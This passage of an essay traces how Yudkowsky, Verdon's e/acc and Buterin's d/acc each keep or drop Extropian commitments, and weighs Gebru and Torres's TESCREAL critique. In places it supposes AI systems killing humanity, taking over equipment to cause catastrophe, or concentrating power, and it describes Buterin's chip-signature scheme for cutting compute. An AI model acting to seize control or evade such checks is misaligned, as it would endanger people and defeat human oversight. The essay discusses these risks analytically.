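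The exception is still very large. If AGI is the quickest way to cure ageing, someone who supports everything except AGI may be putting off most of the transhumanist programme until after their death. Yudkowsky keeps the Extropians' goal but gives up their schedule, which was a large part of the appeal for people who hoped to live to see the results.

### Enhancement and replacement

Enhancement changes a person who goes on living, whereas replacement puts other minds in that person's place. The Extropians allowed for both. More's 1990 definition did not specify whose lives would continue beyond the human form, and the young Yudkowsky accepted either outcome. More wanted enhancement, and he required the consent of everyone involved. His principles therefore rule out replacing people by force, but they allow a world in which people freely stop having children and leave everything to machines.

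Most transhumanists of the time seem to have been thinking about themselves. R. U. Sirius, who edited the transhumanist magazine *h+* in the late 2000s, mostly heard about life extension and other enhancements while working there. Torres agreed that early transhumanists had linked the posthuman future to their own fate, and thought the movement had shifted its emphasis to the far future during the 2000s, as its members realised how many people might live then.

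Truthdig's *Under a Mask of AI Doomerism, the Familiar Face of Eugenics* treats the distinction between two terms from the academic literature, terminal extinction and final extinction, as crucial for understanding Yudkowsky and Soares. Terminal extinction means that the human species dies out, and final extinction means that it dies out without leaving posthuman descendants.

But the two terms do not separate enhancement from replacement. Suppose everyone now alive chooses to become posthuman and lives for another thousand years. The biological species has gone, although nobody has died. Now suppose instead that machines kill everyone and then lead rich lives of their own. If the machines count as descendants, both cases are terminal extinction but not final extinction. More and Yudkowsky could both welcome the thousand-year lives, but they would call the killing mass murder. Someone who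 cares only that intelligence continues has much less reason to prefer one outcome to the other. Verdon comes close to this view, since he wants to minimise the risk to "life itself, as a whole".

Uploading makes it harder to distinguish surviving from being replaced. Suppose a machine scans a dying woman's brain, destroying it, and then runs an exact simulation of it. Max More endorsed uploading in 1996, so he presumably thought a person could survive this. Anyone who thinks she died during the scan will say that a copy has replaced her. Verdon's claim that consciousness must move into machines is therefore ambiguous. He could mean that existing people will move into machines or that new minds will begin there, and only the first would keep anyone alive.

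Palladium's *Make Yourself Human Again* (2023) concluded that e/acc aims at the "replacement and extinction" of humanity. That is unfair to Andreessen, who expects machines to serve people. Truthdig's *Team Human vs. Team Posthuman* quotes an academic paper that calls support for the fastest possible AI development "alarmingly common" among leading researchers and executives. But many people want fast development because they expect to benefit from it. They may be wrong about what AI will do, in which case evidence of danger to humans could change their minds. Such evidence would have less effect on someone who is content for machines to take over.

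### How d/acc would sort technologies

Vitalik Buterin proposed d/acc in November 2023, in a 10,000-word essay that Fortune (2023) described as a response to Andreessen's manifesto. The podcast host Rob Wiblin remarked when interviewing Buterin that Andreessen and an account devoted to the dangers of AI had both shared the essay approvingly. Buterin pictured humanity on a road with a bear behind it and a fork ahead. Standing still is dangerous because the bear will catch up, but one branch leads to a bright castle and the other to a dark one.

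Buterin (2025), in *d/acc*, explained that the "d" stands for decentralised, democratic, differential and defensive. The idea resembles Bostrom's differential technological development, with an additional political test. A technology should help people defend themselves more than it helps anyone attack them, and it should do so without handing more power to a central authority. Some of the examples below are Buterin's own, and the last two apply his tests to other cases:

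| Technology | Does it favour defence? | Does it spread power? | What d/acc recommends |
|---|---|---|---|
| Air filters and pocket virus tests | Yes | Yes | Speed it up |
| Vaccines that any hospital can make from open instructions | Yes | Yes | Speed it up |
| Tags that film everyone and send the video to the authorities | Perhaps | No | Find another defence |
| A free AI that is mainly good at breaking into computers | No | Yes | Do not speed it up |
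| A secret military programme to make viruses deadlier | No | No | Do not speed it up |

Buterin thinks people need both tests. If attacking is easy and power is widely spread, people live in constant danger until someone offers to protect them and stays in charge. If a central authority runs the defences, it may itself cause the disaster. His example was Covid, which he thought might have come from government-funded research. He also rejected simply slowing down, because whoever cheats will get ahead.

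Many technologies are harder to sort than those in the table. An AI that finds flaws in software helps both companies repairing their programs and thieves trying to break into them. It favours defence if companies get it first and act quickly; otherwise it favours attack. Whether a technology favours defence or attack can therefore depend as much on who has it, and when, as on what it does.

AI itself is the hardest case. Buterin put the chance of a terrible outcome at about 10% in 2023, and at 8% or 9% speaking to Wiblin in 2024. He understands why people want many AIs with many owners, but he doubts that such a balance would last. If every AI grows at the same steady rate, a 10% lead stays at 10%. But if an AI's growth rate is proportional to its size, decentralisation would collapse even if nobody planned to centralise anything. By the time the follower has grown tenfold, a leader that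 started 10% ahead has grown a hundredfold and is eleven times the follower's size.

Buterin proposes building tools that extend people's abilities, which he calls "mecha suits for the human mind", rather than independent AIs. He hopes that brain-computer interfaces will eventually let people merge with AI. More and Kurzweil wanted the same enhancement, and it works only if people can keep up with the machines.

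### Buterin's emergency brake

People in AI safety told Buterin that his defences would take decades to build, while superintelligence might arrive within a few years. He found this the most convincing objection to his essay and answered it in 2025. He would start with legal liability, mainly for an AI's users but also for the companies that develop or supply it. More unusually, he suggested holding people liable if an AI takes over their equipment to do catastrophic harm. A hospital or power company would then have a strong reason to secure its computers.

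If that were not enough, he would want the ability to cut the world's available computing power by 90% to 99% for a year or two. Industrial AI chips would stop working unless they received weekly signatures from three international bodies, at least one of them without military ties. The signatures would cover every chip at once, so governments could not easily exempt their own armies. If computing power normally doubles every two years, a 90% cut would return it to its level about seven years earlier, and a 99% cut about thirteen.

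This pause is shorter and more limited than Yudkowsky's ban, and it doesn't affect home computers. It is also very centralised for a movement that calls itself decentralised, because all three bodies must sign and any one of them could stop most of the world's AI by refusing. Buterin calls the pause a stopgap because he expects that a laptop will probably be able to do in five years what a supercomputer can do today.

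### What each camp keeps

Thomas, in *Up/Down Politics and Techno-Human Relations*, calls transhumanism a "distinctly schismatic discourse" and thinks More's efforts to guard his own version of it are futile. More influential transhumanists, including Bostrom and Kurzweil, contradict his central principles. Thomas is hostile to the whole enterprise, but he is right that nobody owns the word. It is more useful to ask which camp keeps which of the Extropians' commitments:

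| Extropian commitment | Yudkowsky | Verdon | Buterin |
|---|---|---|---|
| People choose how to transform themselves | Keeps it, except where the method is superintelligence | Welcomes it, but does not depend on it | Keeps it, and wants the tools to be open |
| People now alive survive to benefit | Puts it first | Cares more that consciousness survives | Keeps it |
| Intelligence expands into space | Keeps it, but will wait | Makes it the main goal | Keeps it |
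| No central authority controls research | Gives it up for superintelligence | Keeps it | Keeps it, apart from the emergency brake |

On paper, Buterin keeps the most of the Extropian programme, partly because he hopes good defences will make it unnecessary to choose between safety and freedom. Where he thinks they might not, he chooses safety for a year or two. Verdon is closest to the Extropians on regulation, which helps to explain why Prisco and More warmed to e/acc. But the Extropians wanted freedom from control so that they could live longer and become more than human. Someone who defends that freedom but is relaxed about whether humans survive is less committed to the purpose it was meant to serve. Yudkowsky has kept more of the purpose and less of the freedom, and More's Principles don't rank the two in a way that would settle which is the greater departure.

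### The TESCREAL thesis

The camps can look much the same to outsiders. In 2023 Torres and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru began to describe them with the acronym TESCREAL, which stands for transhumanism, Extropianism, singularitarianism, cosmism (the hope of spreading through space and redesigning it), rationalism, effective altruism and longtermism. Longtermists believe that effects on the distant future are among the most important considerations in ethics. Torres used to be a longtermist and a transhumanist.

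Gebru and Torres published their full argument in 2024. *The TESCREAL Bundle*, a page from Gebru's research institute, DAIR, presents it as an answer to why so many people want to build AGI. They trace much of the motive to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. According to the abstract, reproduced by the Center for Genetics and Society, they also argue that engineers can test a system with a specific use, but cannot properly test the safety of an undefined one such as AGI.

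Their evidence includes people who appear in several of the groups. Torres told Sirius that Hassabis attended transhumanist conferences before co-founding DeepMind, and that Legg spoke at the Singularity Summits and received money from a Canadian branch of the Singularity Institute. The groups also share a picture of the future. In Truthdig, Torres called the quarrel between longtermists and e/acc a "family dispute" and placed the two an inch apart on an imagined map of ideologies five feet wide, because both want a vast civilisation that spreads consciousness through space.

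AI safety has real personal links to the Extropians. For e/acc, Torres relied mostly on its resemblances to the Extropians and on the name of Verdon's company, which are weaker evidence of descent than personal links.

The charge of eugenics is harder to assess. Torres told Tribune that early transhumanism was "basically eugenics on steroids" (*The Curious Sci-Fi Beliefs of the AI Tech Elite*, 2025). Julian Huxley, who popularised the word "transhumanism", was a leading member of Britain's Eugenics Society. But on coercion, More's Principles are close to the opposite of eugenics, because many eugenicists wanted the state to decide who could have children, while the Extropians wanted people to be able to change their own bodies without the state's permission.

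Individual choice does not remove the whole problem, however. Torres accepts that editing embryos to prevent terrible diseases might sometimes be permissible, but asks by what standard anyone would judge a change to be an enhancement. If most parents chose embryos for high intelligence, they would be ranking future people much as eugenicists did, even though nobody had forced them. The children could not consent, and More's right to experiment on oneself does not settle whether people may experiment on their descendants.

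### Whether the label explains anything

Brennan, in *The “TESCREAL” Bungle*, accepts that Yudkowsky and Andreessen share assumptions that would surprise an outsider, such as that human minds are not unique and that humanity's descendants should spread across the stars. A medieval peasant would similarly notice how much Republicans and Democrats agree about voting and free speech. But Brennan objects that Torres treats everyone who holds one of the beliefs as if they held them all. An effective altruist, for example, may worry about AI but have no interest in becoming posthuman.

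Gebru and Torres apply the term TESCREAL to people who appear to endorse any of seven ideologies. There are 128 possible combinations of accepting or rejecting each one, and only rejecting all seven avoids the label. Hughes, a sociologist long on the left of the transhumanist movement, and his co-author Eli Sennesh complained that the term groups together philosophies that contradict each other. Oliver Habryka, who runs LessWrong, said he had never met anyone who held one of the seven, cosmism.

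Torres had partly answered this in the interview with Sirius, who said that many transhumanists were liberals or socialists. Torres agreed, and explained that the term was meant to capture a "techno-utopian vision" and its worst aspects, which had become the most influential. Torres thought Hughes had mattered much less than Bostrom. That difference is a fair reason to study Bostrom's influence on powerful people, but a label defined by a movement's worst aspects cannot show what its members typically believe. Torres conceded that many people in Silicon Valley would not call themselves transhumanists, and offered only a "strong suspicion" that they had absorbed the ideas anyway.

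Torres's map puts the camps an inch apart because their hopes for the distant future are similar. A map of what people want governments to do about AI would look quite different. Brennan notes that Torres supports a moratorium on AI research, perhaps a permanent one, which puts Torres close to Yudkowsky and far from Verdon. Gebru and Torres also argue that nobody can test AGI for safety, which is close to Yudkowsky's complaint that nobody understands how these systems work. If Gebru and Torres are right, that is a reason not to build AGI, whatever its builders inherited from the Extropians or the eugenicists.
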